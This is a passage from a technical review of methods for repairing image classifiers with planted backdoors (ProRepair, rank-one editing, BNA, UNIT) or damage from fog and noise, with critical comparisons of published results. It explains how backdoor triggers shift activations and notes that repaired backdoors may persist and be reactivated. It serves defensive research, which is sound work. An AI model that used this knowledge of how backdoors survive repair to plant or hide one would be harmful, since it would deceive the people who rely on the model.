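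The inner-product argument may explain why editing late layers works so badly here. A trigger presumably pulls the features of very different images towards those of the attacker's class, so the 50 images have similar features in the late layers but need many different labels. Separating them takes a large change in the weights, which also affects clean images. Ma and colleagues did not measure how similar the features were, but they suggest a related cause: triggers switch on unusual neurons, while PRDNN and APRNN keep the neurons' on/off patterns fixed.

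ProRepair's results vary widely. Each cell in this table of generalisation rates lists ResNet18 first, then VGG.

| Dataset | BadNets | Blend | TrojanNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | 98.4% / 95.2% | 89.8% / 88.8% | 91.9% / 73.8% |
| SVHN | 94.6% / 93.9% | 78.6% / 82.9% | 72.8% / 72.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.8% / 87.2% | 68.0% / 74.3% | 62.4% / 54.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 64.3% / 61.8% | 32.8% / 29.5% | 49.4% / 39.0% |

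The small square is the easiest trigger to repair on every dataset. The worst results are for Blend on CIFAR-100. After repair, ResNet18 correctly classified 70.57% of clean images but only 32.79% of triggered ones, so the trigger still did a lot of harm. The repair also lowered clean accuracy by 4.9 points, the largest loss in the experiment. Even so, the best rival method, SEAM, reached only 5.14% on triggered images. Ma and colleagues do not report attack success, so it is unclear how many of the remaining errors the attacker still controls.

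CIFAR-100 may be difficult partly because 50 images cannot cover its 100 classes, and a random draw would include only about 40. But the BadNets result shows that the repair can also help classes with no example in the repair set. The generalisation rate was above 60% for both architectures, and it could hardly have exceeded 50% if the repair had helped only the classes in the set. The edit must therefore have weakened the trigger's general effect on the features.

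ProRepair was also tested against two other kinds of backdoor. The CIFAR-10 test used an all-to-all version of BadNets, which sends each class to the next one instead of sending everything to one class. The GTSRB test used SIG, which overlays a wave pattern on some training images of the attacker's class but leaves their labels correct, so checking the labels would not reveal the attack. ProRepair's generalisation rates were 86.7% and 74.1% against all-to-all BadNets and 69.5% and 59.8% against SIG. Its accuracy losses were below two points except for ResNet18 with SIG, which lost 4.7.

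ProRepair also works with smooth activation functions, because the verifier can bound them with straight lines. With the BadNets trigger on GTSRB, it reached 92.2% generalisation in a GELU network and 95.6% in a tanh network, losing about 1.4 points of accuracy in each. On CIFAR-10, it reached 74.0% with GELU and 82.3% with tanh, losing 1.9 and 3.9 points.

### How secure is the lead?

All of these comparisons come from the team that built ProRepair, and some of the rival methods did much better elsewhere. In their own tests on ResNet18 with 1% of the training data, Zhu and colleagues report a score called fidelity:

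(accuracy after − attack success after) / accuracy before

SEAM scored 94.72% on GTSRB and 89.04% on CIFAR-10. Attack success cannot be negative, so the CIFAR-10 network must have kept at least 89% of its original accuracy. In Ma and colleagues' tests on the same architecture and dataset, networks repaired with SEAM kept only 47% to 69%.

Zhu and colleagues used a different attack, TrojanNet, which attaches a small trigger-detecting network to the victim model. Ma and colleagues also changed SEAM. They ran the forgetting step on the 50 triggered images instead of wrongly labelled clean ones, and added the triggered images to the recovery step. They expected this to remove the backdoor more effectively, but they give no results for the original version. The change may have weakened the method, so ProRepair's lead over SEAM is uncertain.

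I-REPAIR's results are also odd. It is designed to correct a given set of errors, but in five of the 24 settings it corrected none of the 50 images. Against the all-to-all attack on ResNet18, however, it corrected all 50 and reached a generalisation rate of 77.6%, nine points below ProRepair's, with almost the same accuracy. There also appears to be a copying error, because the SEAM and I-REPAIR results for a leaky ReLU network on GTSRB match those for the ordinary VGG11 to the last digit in both accuracy and generalisation.

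APRNN lost between 39 and 92 points of accuracy on the VGG networks it managed to repair. Sun and colleagues found that it removed most of a patch backdoor from a VGG16 network and lost only 0.1% of accuracy. They used different data and measured attack success instead of correct answers, but a difference this large suggests that APRNN's performance depends heavily on the set-up.

No one appears to have independently replicated ProRepair's backdoor results. Ma and colleagues have released their code, data and models, so other researchers could check the results. They could start by repeating the experiment with several random draws of 50 images, since the published results give one figure per setting and do not show how much it depends on the draw.

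### From ten images to a hundred

Ma and colleagues also varied the number of triggered images from 10 to 100. ProRepair kept its accuracy stable and generalised better than PRDNN and APRNN at every size. They report considerable generalisation even from small repair sets, but plot these results without giving exact values.

PRDNN and APRNN generalised better with more images, but both began to run out of memory or fail to find a solution, especially on datasets with many classes. Ma and colleagues suggest that each new image forces the repair to change the behaviour of some additional on/off patterns, but that a backdoor may involve far more patterns than there are images. If so, adding images would help these two methods only slowly, and they might exceed the solver's limits before removing the backdoor.

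For SEAM and I-REPAIR, the researchers also varied the amount of clean data, using 1%, 2% or 5% of the training set along with 20, 50 or 100 triggered images. SEAM generally improved with more clean data. I-REPAIR did no better against the Blend attack when given more clean or triggered images. ProRepair did better than both methods in most of these combinations.

### What the box contributes

To test the box search, Ma and colleagues replaced it with gradient descent on a single point in feature space and left the rest of ProRepair unchanged. Both versions preserved accuracy well, but the box version generalised better in every backdoor and corruption setting they tried. This fits the one-feature example, in which a single-point search would stop just inside the border of the preimage. A new triggered image with slightly different features could then fall outside the preimage, whereas the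 centre of a box leaves some room for such differences.

The radius has a similar effect. Increasing a very small radius improves generalisation, but at 2.0 the results become slightly worse because the straight lines that bound each ReLU fit less tightly over a large box, which makes the overall bounds too pessimistic.

These tests do not separate the benefit of ProRepair's method from that of simply training the extractor, because they do not include ordinary fine-tuning on the same 50 images and labels with the head frozen. The single-point version also kept its accuracy, so freezing the head or stopping early may be enough to preserve accuracy, and the box may be needed only for better generalisation.

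### Damage that average accuracy can hide

Ma and colleagues report accuracy over the whole test set, which can conceal a large loss in one class. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared each class's accuracy before and after repair for six other methods, each given 5% of the training data as clean images. One method, which prunes neurons sensitive to small disturbances, reduced overall accuracy on CIFAR-100 by only 1.9 points after a BadNets attack, but the worst-affected class, which was the attacker's class in all three runs, lost 52 points. Another method raised overall accuracy by 0.7 points after a different attack, but in each run at least one class lost 24 points or more.

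If the test set has C classes of equal size and accuracy on one of them falls by δ points, overall accuracy falls by only δ/C points. A loss of 52 points in one of 100 classes lowers the average by about half a point, and gains in other classes can offset even that.

ProRepair may be prone to this kind of damage because its repair set contains only faulty samples. In an attack that sends every triggered image to one class, images that truly belong to that class are still classified correctly, so they are never in the set. All 50 images push features out of the attacker's class, and none helps keep the images that belong there. On CIFAR-100, a network that could no longer recognise the attacker's class at all would lose at most one point of overall accuracy. ProRepair lost between 2.3 and 4.9 points on that dataset, which could include such a failure. Other classes should be checked too, because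 in 36 of the 48 combinations that Song and colleagues report, the attacker's class was never the one with the largest loss.

A low attack success rate after repair may not last. Song and colleagues cite two studies in which suppressed backdoors could quickly recover or be reactivated. Ma and colleagues measured their networks immediately after repair and did not test whether the backdoor would return, for example after further fine-tuning.

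## Repairing a backdoor with one cleaned image or with clean images only

An operator without the 50 triggered images that ProRepair uses may still have one triggered image and a copy without the trigger, or only ordinary images. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) repair networks with one such pair in *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*. Two earlier methods, from 2023 and 2024, need only ordinary images and correct the network's activations.

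### Editing one layer as a memory

The pair method uses rank-one editing, which treats a layer as a memory that returns a value for each key. The key k is the list of features that enter the layer (in a convolutional layer, the features at one position in the image), and the value is v = Wk, where W is the layer's weight matrix. One edit should change the network's response to every instance of the concept that the key represents. The technique comes from work on image generators, where it let a user replace every dome in the generated pictures with a tree, and *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules* (2021) applied it to classifiers.

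Yang and colleagues take the key k* from the triggered image and the target value v* from its cleaned version. The network already classifies the cleaned version correctly, so v* is a value that the later layers can handle. The edit has to give k* this value and change the values of all other keys as little as possible. Let K be a matrix with one column for each known key, and let C = KKᵀ. For a linear layer, the best edit is

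W′ = W + (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

The added term is a column of numbers multiplied by a row, which makes it a matrix of rank one. It changes the value of any other key k by

(v* − Wk*) × (k*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

Here v* − Wk* is the correction, and the fraction is the share of it applied to k. Without C, the share would depend only on the inner product of k and k*, which is why repairs based on a single input often fail on the next one.

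*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) uses the same closed-form solution to change single facts in language models. Non-linear layers need an iterative search, so Yang and colleagues take small gradient steps and project the weights back to the permitted form every ten steps.

### What the cleaned copy adds

An example shows what the pair and C each contribute. Suppose a layer receives two features. The first is +1 for a stop sign and −1 for a warning sign, and the second is 1 if the sign has a sticker and 0 if it doesn't. The layer outputs both unchanged. The later layers output "speed limit" if the second feature is at least as large as the absolute value of the first. One of the 100 known images is a stop sign with a sticker, so its key is (1, 1).

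Its cleaned version has the value (1, 0), so the correction is (1, 0) − (1, 1) = (0, −1). The matrix C has the rows (100, 1) and (1, 1), which gives C⁻¹k* = (0, 1). The share that each key receives is therefore just its second feature. The table shows the layer's second output, which should be zero:

| Image | Key | Before the edit | After the edit | After the same edit without C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
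| Stickered stop sign | (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Clean stop sign | (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Stickered warning sign | (−1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The edit also corrects the network's prediction for the stickered warning sign, which was not in the repair set, and leaves its prediction for the clean sign unchanged. Without C, the edit does not correct the prediction for the stickered sign, and it changes the prediction for the clean one.

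Now suppose the operator has no cleaned version and knows only that the right answer for this image is "stop". Without the pair to compare, the operator can't tell what the sticker added. The value (3, 1) produces the right answer, so the correction could be (2, 0). C still applies the correction to every stickered sign, but it is wrong for most of them. For example, it moves the stickered warning sign from (−1, 1) to (1, 1), and the network still answers "speed limit".

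The example is easier than a real case because the sticker has its own feature and adds the same amount to every image. Real layers mix the trigger with other features, so the separation will be less clean.

The method also uses more data than "one sample" suggests. Computing C requires the keys of many other images, and the analysis by Yang and colleagues assumes that some of those images are triggered. The algorithm also checks accuracy after each round of editing, which requires labelled images. An operator who bought the network and has only one pair could not run the algorithm as published.

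Yang and colleagues give two formal results to explain why so little data is enough, but neither adds much. The first is that k* lies in the span of the known keys, which is true by definition because they include k* among those keys. The second is that the network's error on the relevant features vanishes as the training loss goes to zero. They prove this by assuming that the training loss contains a term for exactly that error, but an ordinary classifier's loss has no such term.

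### Choosing which layer to edit

Earlier work usually edited the last convolutional layer. When Yang and colleagues edited the layers of a ResNet-18 one at a time, the best layer varied with the dataset and the type of failure, so they choose it by attribution, which divides a change in the network's output among its internal features. Let x̃ be the triggered image, x its cleaned version, and aᵢ feature i in the layer. The attribution of that feature is

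Mᵢ = (aᵢ(x) − aᵢ(x̃)) × average of ∂f/∂aᵢ on the straight line from x̃ to x

A feature scores high if it differs between the two images and influences the output. The attributions in each layer are supposed to add up to the same total, f(x) − f(x̃), so that layers of different sizes are comparable. They are guaranteed to add up to this total only if the features change at a constant rate along the line. The implementation also estimates the average from two points, so the totals are approximate.

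Because each layer's attributions add up to the same total, the totals can't be used to rank the layers. The method therefore multiplies each layer's attributions by its editing direction, C⁻¹k*, and edits the layer where the result is largest. After each round of editing, it recomputes the scores and may move to another layer. It stops once the outputs for x and x̃ are close enough. If accuracy has fallen by more than a set limit (3% for backdoors), it discards the last round.

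In a supplement, *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* compares the method's choice of layer with the results of editing each layer separately. The method picked the best layer in four of five ResNet-18 networks, four of five ResNet-34 networks and one of two EfficientNet-B4 networks. The best layer was among its top five candidates in every case.

### Results with one cleaned image

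Yang and colleagues used a Firefox logo, blended into images at half strength, as the backdoor trigger. They added it to 1% of the training images in CIFAR-10 and 0.1% of those in ImageNet, then trained a ResNet-18 on each dataset.

| Method | Cleaned images | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 attack success | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | – | 93.67% | 99.94% | 69.05% | 87.24% |
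| Fine-tuning | 1 | 90.83% | 73.07% | 65.95% | 79.91% |
| Fine-tuning | 20 | 91.58% | 13.22% | 68.42% | 21.86% |
| Rank-one edit, last layer | 1 | 92.93% | 2.57% | 67.87% | 3.01% |
| Rank-one edit, chosen layers | 1 | 93.65% | 1.34% | 66.77% | 1.61% |
| Rank-one edit, chosen layers | 20 | 93.61% | 0.26% | 68.84% | 0.12% |

One pair almost stopped the attack on both datasets. On ImageNet it reduced accuracy by 2.3 points, and using 20 pairs cut that loss to 0.2 points. With the first logo, choosing which layer to edit made little difference compared with editing the last layer, which kept more accuracy with one pair on ImageNet. The choice mattered more with a second logo, a phoenix. With one pair on ImageNet, attack success was 15.2% after editing the last layer and 6.2% after editing the chosen layers.

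Two further tests used networks with a backdoor that responded to several versions of the trigger. In the first, the logo appeared at four strengths, and repairing the network with a single triggered image left attack success at 5.2–7.9% at every strength. In the second, the logo appeared in different places. Repairing the network with an image that had the logo at the bottom right reduced attack success to 6.4% for that position and to 9.0–9.5% for the top left, centre and bottom left.

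These figures are all attack success rates, so they cannot be compared with ProRepair's average generalisation rate of 73%. The published tables give only one result per setting, so readers cannot tell how much the result depends on which image the operator has.

In the other two failures that Yang and colleagues treat, the network gives the right answer for a bad reason, so the samples are not faulty in the usual sense. A spurious correlation arises when an irrelevant feature often appears with a class in the training data. To create one, they put the logo on half of the training images of one CIFAR-10 class. The network then recognised 94.4% of that class without the logo and 100% with it, a gap of 5.6 points. Repair with one cleaned image reduced the gap to 1.9 points, and repair with 20 reduced it to 0.1, whereas fine-tuning with 20 images widened it to 10.7. The test covers only images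 of that class, so it doesn't show whether the logo still makes the network assign images of other classes to it.

The most realistic case is a classifier of skin lesions. Some photographs of benign lesions in its training data show coloured patches, and the classifier recognised 87.5% of benign lesions with a patch but only 61.5% of those without one. Yang and colleagues cleaned ten photographs by hand, covering the patches with skin from elsewhere in the picture. The repair narrowed the gap from 26 points to 1.5, while fine-tuning on 20 photographs narrowed it to 11.5. The repair lowered accuracy on the patched images to 62.5%, which is an accurate measure of how well the network recognises benign lesions.

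Feature leakage means that a network's attributions fall partly on an uninformative area. Each test image contains a digit and an empty block. Repair with one cleaned image reduced a measure of leakage into the block from 3.60 to 2.42, about two thirds of its original value, and lowered accuracy by 0.14 points.

### Is the pair the reason it works?

The comparison with fine-tuning fits the idea that the pair isolates the trigger's effect. Attack success on CIFAR-10 was 73% after fine-tuning and 2.6% after the last-layer edit, although both methods changed the same layer and used one cleaned image. But the methods also differ in other ways, since the edit uses C and can change the weights in only one direction. Yang and colleagues describe the fine-tuning data as cleaned images, and if none of them contained the trigger, fine-tuning had no examples of it to learn from. A direct test would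 be to run the same rank-one edit using one triggered image with a correct label and no cleaned copy.

If this explanation is right, one pair should be enough only for triggers that affect every image in much the same way, as a fixed logo probably does. It should work less well for triggers that differ from image to image, which the experiments with this method did not test. However, research on activations suggests that many kinds of trigger have a similar effect on every image.

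### Undoing the trigger's shift

Li, Xiang and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations*, found that a successful trigger shifts a layer's activations in a similar direction for different images. In a clean network, adding the same pattern to the images hardly shifts the activations.

Suppose the trigger adds the same amount ε to every input. A neuron with weights w then receives the same extra w·ε from every triggered input, and subtracting it returns the neuron's activations to their usual distribution. For a simplified two-class network with one hidden layer, Li and colleagues prove that the share of triggered inputs classified correctly rises steadily as the correction goes from none to full. The proof also assumes normally distributed inputs, so experiments are needed to determine whether the result holds in a deep network.

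The BNA method starts with a detector that tries to reconstruct a trigger for each pair of classes and flags any that are suspiciously small. BNA adds the reconstructed trigger to clean images. It then gives every neuron its own shift, scale and limits, and tunes these until the activations on triggered images have nearly the same distribution as those on clean ones. In a network with batch normalisation, which already subtracts a stored mean from each activation and divides by a stored spread, BNA adjusts those stored values instead. ResNet-18 has fewer than 10,000 of them, compared with about 11 million trainable weights, which BNA leaves unchanged.

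The original network stays in use and classifies each image first. The corrected copy runs only if the original assigns the image to the attacker's class. If their predictions differ, the system returns the copy's prediction and flags the image as triggered. The repair therefore doesn't affect clean images that the original assigns to any other class.

The main experiments used a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and 1,000 clean images. BNA needed no real triggered images.

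| Trigger | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Attack success before | Attack success after | Generalisation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch (BadNets) | 91.2% | 90.3% | 95.7% | 1.4% | 88.4% |
| Slight warping (WaNet) | 90.3% | 89.5% | 91.5% | 0.4% | 85.3% |
| Blended picture (Blend) | 92.6% | 89.4% | 97.3% | 12.8% | 62.5% |
| Wave pattern (SIG) | 92.7% | 87.2% | 99.9% | 1.6% | 33.6% |

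The first two results are close to the accuracy on clean images, which is about the best any repair could achieve. The success with WaNet also indirectly supports one-pair editing, since it suggests that even a warp has largely the same effect across images. With the wave pattern, the attacker controls the answer for fewer than 2% of triggered images after the repair, but the network still misclassifies two thirds of all triggered images. A pattern that covers the whole image may be hard to reconstruct, and a poor reconstruction would leave part of the real shift uncorrected.

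BNA needs few clean images. With 100 instead of 1,000, its generalisation rate for the small patch was still 88.1%. Neural Cleanse, which fine-tunes the whole network on a reconstructed trigger, reached 68.4% with the same 100 images. However, BNA does nothing if the detector misses the backdoor.

BNA can wrongly flag clean images of the attacker's class as triggered. For the small patch, it did so for 13.9% of them, changing correct predictions to wrong ones. That class makes up a tenth of the test set, and overall accuracy fell by only 0.9 points.

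### Limiting every neuron

A method can do without the reconstructed trigger as well. Cheng, Shen and colleagues, in *UNIT* (2024), start from the observation that certain neurons have much higher activations on triggered images than on clean ones. UNIT gives every neuron an upper limit and cuts off anything above it:

a′ = min(a, β)

The limits are hard to set without a triggered image. One simple rule sets each neuron's limit a fixed number of standard deviations above its mean activation on clean images. Against DFST, an attack that changes the style of the whole image, a limit of 3.5 standard deviations kept accuracy at 90% but left attack success at 20%. Lowering the limit to 1.5 standard deviations reduced attack success to 4%, but accuracy fell to 40%.

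UNIT instead learns a separate limit for each neuron by gradient descent on

classification loss on clean images + α × sum of all limits

The second term lowers every limit, while the first counteracts this where clean images need high activations, so the limits should fall furthest on neurons that mostly serve the backdoor. After each of 50 steps, UNIT measures accuracy on a separate part of the clean data. It doubles α if accuracy has dropped by no more than two points and halves it otherwise. It keeps the tightest limits that stay within this two-point drop.

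UNIT used 5% of the CIFAR-10 training set (2,500 labelled images) to reduce attack success from 98.4% to 3.2% on average over 14 attacks. Accuracy fell from 94.3% to 91.8%, and the repair took about 20 seconds. The hardest attack was Adap-Blend, which is designed to make triggered and clean images have similar internal representations. It still succeeded 15% of the time after the repair. In a Vision Transformer, UNIT reduced attack success from 100% to 5.8% and lowered accuracy by 3.2 points.

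Upper limits on activations cannot correct a trigger that works by lowering them. Cheng and colleagues report attack success but not correct classification, so UNIT may have the same weakness that BNA showed on the wave pattern.

Their comparison adds to the doubt about how fairly Ma and colleagues tested SEAM. With the same 5% of clean data as UNIT, SEAM reduced attack success to 8.1% and lost less than 3 points of accuracy. In Ma and colleagues' tests, which used 1% of clean data, it lost 33 points.

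### Losses in single classes

The accuracy figures for all three methods are averages over the whole test set, so they can hide the kind of damage to single classes that Song and colleagues found. Their September 2026 paper also proposes a measure of it. For each class c, the preservation loss is

D_c = max(0, accuracy on c before repair − accuracy on c after repair)

Gains count as zero, so improvement in one class does not offset harm to another. Song and colleagues report the largest D_c and the average D_c over the worst-affected fifth of the classes (two for CIFAR-10 and 20 for CIFAR-100). The average distinguishes a repair that harms one class from one that harms many.

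They choose which version of each repair to assess as an ordinary evaluation would. Of the versions with attack success of at most 10%, they take the one with the highest overall accuracy, and only then look at the classes. These are some of the results, in percentage points:

| Dataset and attack | Repair | Change in overall accuracy | Average loss, worst fifth of classes | Loss, worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
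| CIFAR-10, BadNets | Fine-tuning | −0.6 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| CIFAR-100, BadNets | Fine-pruning | −0.6 | 6.5 | 16.0 |
| CIFAR-100, WaNet | ANP | +2.2 | 4.3 | 16.7 |
| Traffic signs, BadNets | D3 | +0.4 | 4.5 | 17.2 |
| Traffic signs, Input-Aware | I-BAU | +0.7 | 6.6 | 25.2 |

Fine-pruning removes neurons that are rarely active on clean images and then fine-tunes the rest. ANP removes neurons that are sensitive to small disturbances, D3 moves the weights away from their backdoored values, and I-BAU trains against disturbances that imitate a trigger. Input-Aware is an attack that makes a different trigger for each image.

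An operator cannot simply check a few classes known to be fragile, because different repair methods often harm different classes. Song and colleagues compared pairs of repair methods applied to the same attack. Of the classes badly affected by either method, a median of only 22% were badly affected by both. Averaging across classes with equal weights doesn't reliably reveal this harm either. On traffic signs, where class sizes vary widely, 14 of 16 repairs kept or improved this average, but all 14 still harmed some classes.

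Part of the worst-class loss is probably due to chance. CIFAR-100 has 100 test images per class. Suppose a repair changed the result for 20% of test images at random, half from right to wrong and half from wrong to right. The change in a class's accuracy would then have a standard deviation of about 4.5 points, and the worst of the 100 classes would typically lose about 11 points even if the repair did no real damage to any of them. Chance could explain the smaller losses on that dataset, but losses of 25 points or more are far too large to be due to chance.

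### Accuracy compared with what?

The measured accuracy loss also depends on how accurate the network was before repair. In the preprint *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) found that the networks for three of the 16 attacks in BackdoorBench, including WaNet and Input-Aware, are trained with a flawed learning-rate schedule. The first reduction comes at epoch 100, when training ends, so these networks have unusually low accuracy before repair. Fine-tuning raises it to a more normal level, which the benchmark counts as an improvement from the repair.

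To separate the effects, Xu and colleagues trained a twin of each attacked network in the same way but with at most ten poisoned images (the benchmark does not accept zero), then applied the same repair to it. The twin has no working backdoor, so removing one cannot explain any accuracy it loses. For three repairs related to fine-tuning, the twin of the WaNet network gained an average of 1.84 points of accuracy. When the researchers corrected only the schedule, it lost 0.78 points. Giving the flawed schedule to the twin of a BadNets network turned a loss of 0.50 points into a gain of 2.08.

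This may explain some of the gains that Song and colleagues observed. The largest gain, 5.2 points, came from fine-pruning a CIFAR-100 network attacked with Input-Aware. That network had started at 63.6%, six points below the WaNet network.

Repair also lowers accuracy in the twins, which have no backdoor to remove. For BadNets on CIFAR-10, seven of eight methods lowered the twin's accuracy by between 0.13 points (fine-tuning) and 5.70 points (I-BAU), and the eighth destroyed it in most runs. The loss rises steeply when clean data are scarce. Fine-pruning lowered the accuracy of a network without a backdoor by 3.79 points with 1% of the clean data and by 0.28 points with all of it. UNIT also lowered accuracy by 0.3 to 2.8 points on six clean networks. BNA avoids this loss by changing a network only if its detector finds a backdoor.

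Comparisons between papers are unreliable for similar reasons. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025, *SoK*) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and ran more than 3,000 experiments with 16 of the methods. They found that a method's effectiveness varied substantially with the dataset, the network and the attack.

### Suppressed or removed?

Song and colleagues cite two studies of returning backdoors. One of them, *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024), reports that repaired networks can keep features of the backdoor that an attacker may use to reactivate it. Most of the results above are therefore more accurately described as suppressing a backdoor than as removing it.

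By design, BNA and UNIT leave the backdoored weights in place and correct the activations as the network runs, so a copy of the network without the corrections has a working backdoor. Rank-one editing does change the weights, but it may not erase what they stored. *Keys to Robust Edits* (2024), a study of language models, shows that such an edit adds a new association to the layer's memory without replacing the old one. In an image classifier, the edit would likewise offset the trigger's effect while the original response to it stayed in the weights. Later fine-tuning could disrupt this offset, so an operator who continues to train a repaired network should test it for the backdoor again.

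## Repairing image classifiers against fog, blur and noise

A backdoor trigger is either present or absent, and it usually adds much the same pattern to every image. Fog, blur and noise vary in strength, and their effect also depends on the image, so a repair has to work on images that differ from the faulty samples in both content and severity of corruption.

### One hundred corrupted digits

Ma and colleagues compared four provable methods on MNIST-C, a corrupted version of the MNIST handwritten digits. It has 15 sets of 10,000 digits. Fourteen sets have one type of corruption each, such as fog or motion blur, and the fifteenth is an undamaged copy. For each set, they repaired a network with 100 digits from a pool of 1,000 and measured the generalisation rate on the other 9,000. The table shows the results for a network with six hidden layers of 100 neurons, which classifies 96.29% of clean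 digits correctly.

| Method | Average generalisation rate | Average accuracy loss (points) | Average time | Generalisation rate, fog | Accuracy loss, fog (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 75.26% | – | – | 23.20% | – |
| ProRepair | 88.08% | 0.69 | 1.6 s | 81.93% | 1.75 |
| APRNN | 80.25% | 2.85 | 100 s | 56.21% | 2.64 |
| PRDNN | 76.71% | 2.53 | 5.1 s | 30.03% | 6.88 |
| REASSURE | 75.39% | 0 | 32 min | 23.20% | 0 |

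Every method corrected all 100 digits in every repair set, so the methods differed only in their effect on other digits. PRDNN raised accuracy on foggy digits by about as many points as it lowered accuracy on clean ones. REASSURE did not improve accuracy on new foggy digits, which matches the earlier test by Tao and colleagues.

ProRepair may outperform the other methods because it edits the early layers. Fog lightens most of a digit's background, so a change near the input could offset it for many digits, whereas a late layer receives features that the fog has already distorted. Ma and colleagues did not test this explanation.

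They also repaired two networks with nine hidden layers, one with 100 neurons per layer and one with 200. Across all three networks, the accuracy loss averaged 1.76 points for ProRepair, 8.97 for APRNN and 10.39 for PRDNN. The averages for APRNN and PRDNN are three to four times their losses on the six-layer network alone, so the deeper networks lost much more accuracy under both methods. APRNN also found no solution for the largest network when the digits were rescaled. All three networks are tiny by current standards and process small greyscale images.

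### Why easy corruptions leave little to gain

The averages hide large differences between corruptions. The last column shows how much of the network's error on new digits ProRepair removed.

| Corruption | Before repair | PRDNN | APRNN | ProRepair | Errors removed by ProRepair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 23.2% | 30.0% | 56.2% | 81.9% | 76% |
| Brightness | 39.9% | 45.3% | 65.8% | 83.5% | 73% |
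| Stripe | 54.5% | 60.1% | 67.4% | 78.7% | 53% |
| Edges only | 61.1% | 61.6% | 65.0% | 72.5% | 29% |
| Motion blur | 73.4% | 73.9% | 78.6% | 87.8% | 54% |
| Impulse noise | 88.1% | 87.8% | 84.1% | 90.6% | 21% |
| Glass blur | 92.7% | 91.2% | 90.9% | 92.9% | 3% |
| Shot noise | 95.2% | 94.7% | 94.0% | 95.7% | 11% |

Fog and brightness account for more than half of ProRepair's total gain over the 15 sets, partly because some other sets leave less room for improvement. The network's accuracy on clean digits, about 96%, is a practical ceiling, and its accuracy on shot noise starts only one point below that.

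Limited room for improvement can't be the whole explanation, because glass blur left 3.6 points of room and ProRepair gained only 0.2. The repair set probably matters too. The network misclassifies 3.7% of clean digits and 4.8% of those with shot noise, so up to three quarters of its shot-noise errors could be badly written digits that it would get wrong without the noise. A hundred such errors contain little information about noise. By contrast, the network misclassifies 76.8% of digits with fog, so at least 95% of those errors are on digits that it classifies correctly without the fog.

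Repair can reduce accuracy on easy corruptions. PRDNN and APRNN each lowered accuracy on the type of digit being repaired in 8 of the 15 sets. An operator whose network already classified 90% of noisy images correctly would have done better to leave it unrepaired than to use either method.

Some of the small gains may not be real. The network makes 371 errors on the 10,000 undamaged digits, but 331 of them are in the held-out part, which leaves only 40 in the pool of 1,000, too few for 100 faulty samples. REASSURE raised accuracy on the held-out digits from 96.32% to 96.99%. That is about 60 of the 9,000 digits, which matches the number of missing samples. It gained nothing on ten other sets. The researchers most likely filled up the repair set with held-out digits, and REASSURE's small gains on dotted lines, shot noise and spatter suggest that they did the same there. If so, most of ProRepair's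 half-point gains on those sets come from digits in its repair set. This problem doesn't affect the fog results, since a pool of 1,000 foggy digits contains hundreds of errors.

### Turning failures into training data

Larger image classifiers have mostly been repaired differently. The operator uses the failures to decide how to alter the original training images, then trains on the altered versions. This method requires the training data and offers no guarantee, but it lets a few failures influence tens of thousands of examples.

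Ren, Yu and colleagues, in *Few-Shot Guided Mix for DNN Repairing* (2020), start from a fixed list of image operations O₁ to O₇. These are stretching the contrast, rotating the image, inverting its bright pixels, and the four combinations of the three. For each failed image x with correct label y, the method looks for the mixture of operations that makes the network classify it correctly:

minimise over w: loss(f(w₁O₁(x) + … + w₇O₇(x)), y)

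Each failure yields one list of weights w. The method fits a Gaussian mixture model, a probability distribution with several peaks, to these lists and draws similar new lists from it. It then makes two altered copies of every training image, using a different new list for each copy. Training minimises the ordinary loss on the original image plus a penalty for giving the three versions different answers.

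This logic has a gap. The weights describe what turns a failed image into one the network can handle, but the method applies them to images the network already handles. If the failures have low contrast, for instance, stretching the contrast may well correct them. But stretching the contrast of a clean training image doesn't make it look like a failure, so the network still gets no low-contrast images to learn from.

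Ren and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with a Wide ResNet. They degraded the images with mixtures of the same seven operations, so the test shows little about fog or sensor noise. They repaired the network with 1,000 misclassified images and measured accuracy on the rest, where the original network scores zero by definition.

| Method | With 1,000 failures only | With failures and 50,000 training images |
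|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 13.7% | 15.4% |
| AugMix (random mixtures) | 22.3% | 26.3% |
| Few-shot guided mix | 26.9% | 27.2% |

Mixtures learned from the failures scored 4.6 points higher than random mixtures when the training data were missing, but only 0.9 points higher when the data were available. The method may therefore be most useful to operators who have lost the original data but have 1,000 failures. The published comparison does not include accuracy on ordinary images.

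These percentages are not generalisation rates, because they leave out the degraded images that the network already got right. If the network was right on a share a of all degraded images and the repair recovers a share r of the rest, the generalisation rate is at most

a + (1 − a) r

With a = 60% and r = 27%, that is about 71%. The true rate is lower if the repair makes some correct answers wrong, which a test on failures alone cannot detect. Such a test also slightly overstates every method's benefit, since a network that just made different mistakes would get some of these images right.

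DeepRepair, a 2021 method, tries to produce training images that do resemble the failures. According to *PatchNAS* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2023), it trains a style-transfer model on the failed images. This model separates what an image shows from how it looks, so it can redraw a clean picture of a dog with the haze or grain of a failed picture of a lorry. DeepRepair then retrains the network on the redrawn images, which keep the labels of the clean originals. This avoids the gap in few-shot guided mix if the style-transfer model captures the corruption and not another feature the failures share.

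### Changing the structure of one block

A network's architecture may also limit how well it handles corruption, so *ArchRepair* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2023) edits both the weights and the operations in one block, a group of neighbouring layers. It uses 1,000 failures and the full training set.

ArchRepair begins by choosing the block. Let m be the share of misclassified images on which a neuron is active, and c the share of correctly classified images on which it is active. The neuron's suspiciousness is

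s = m / (m + c)

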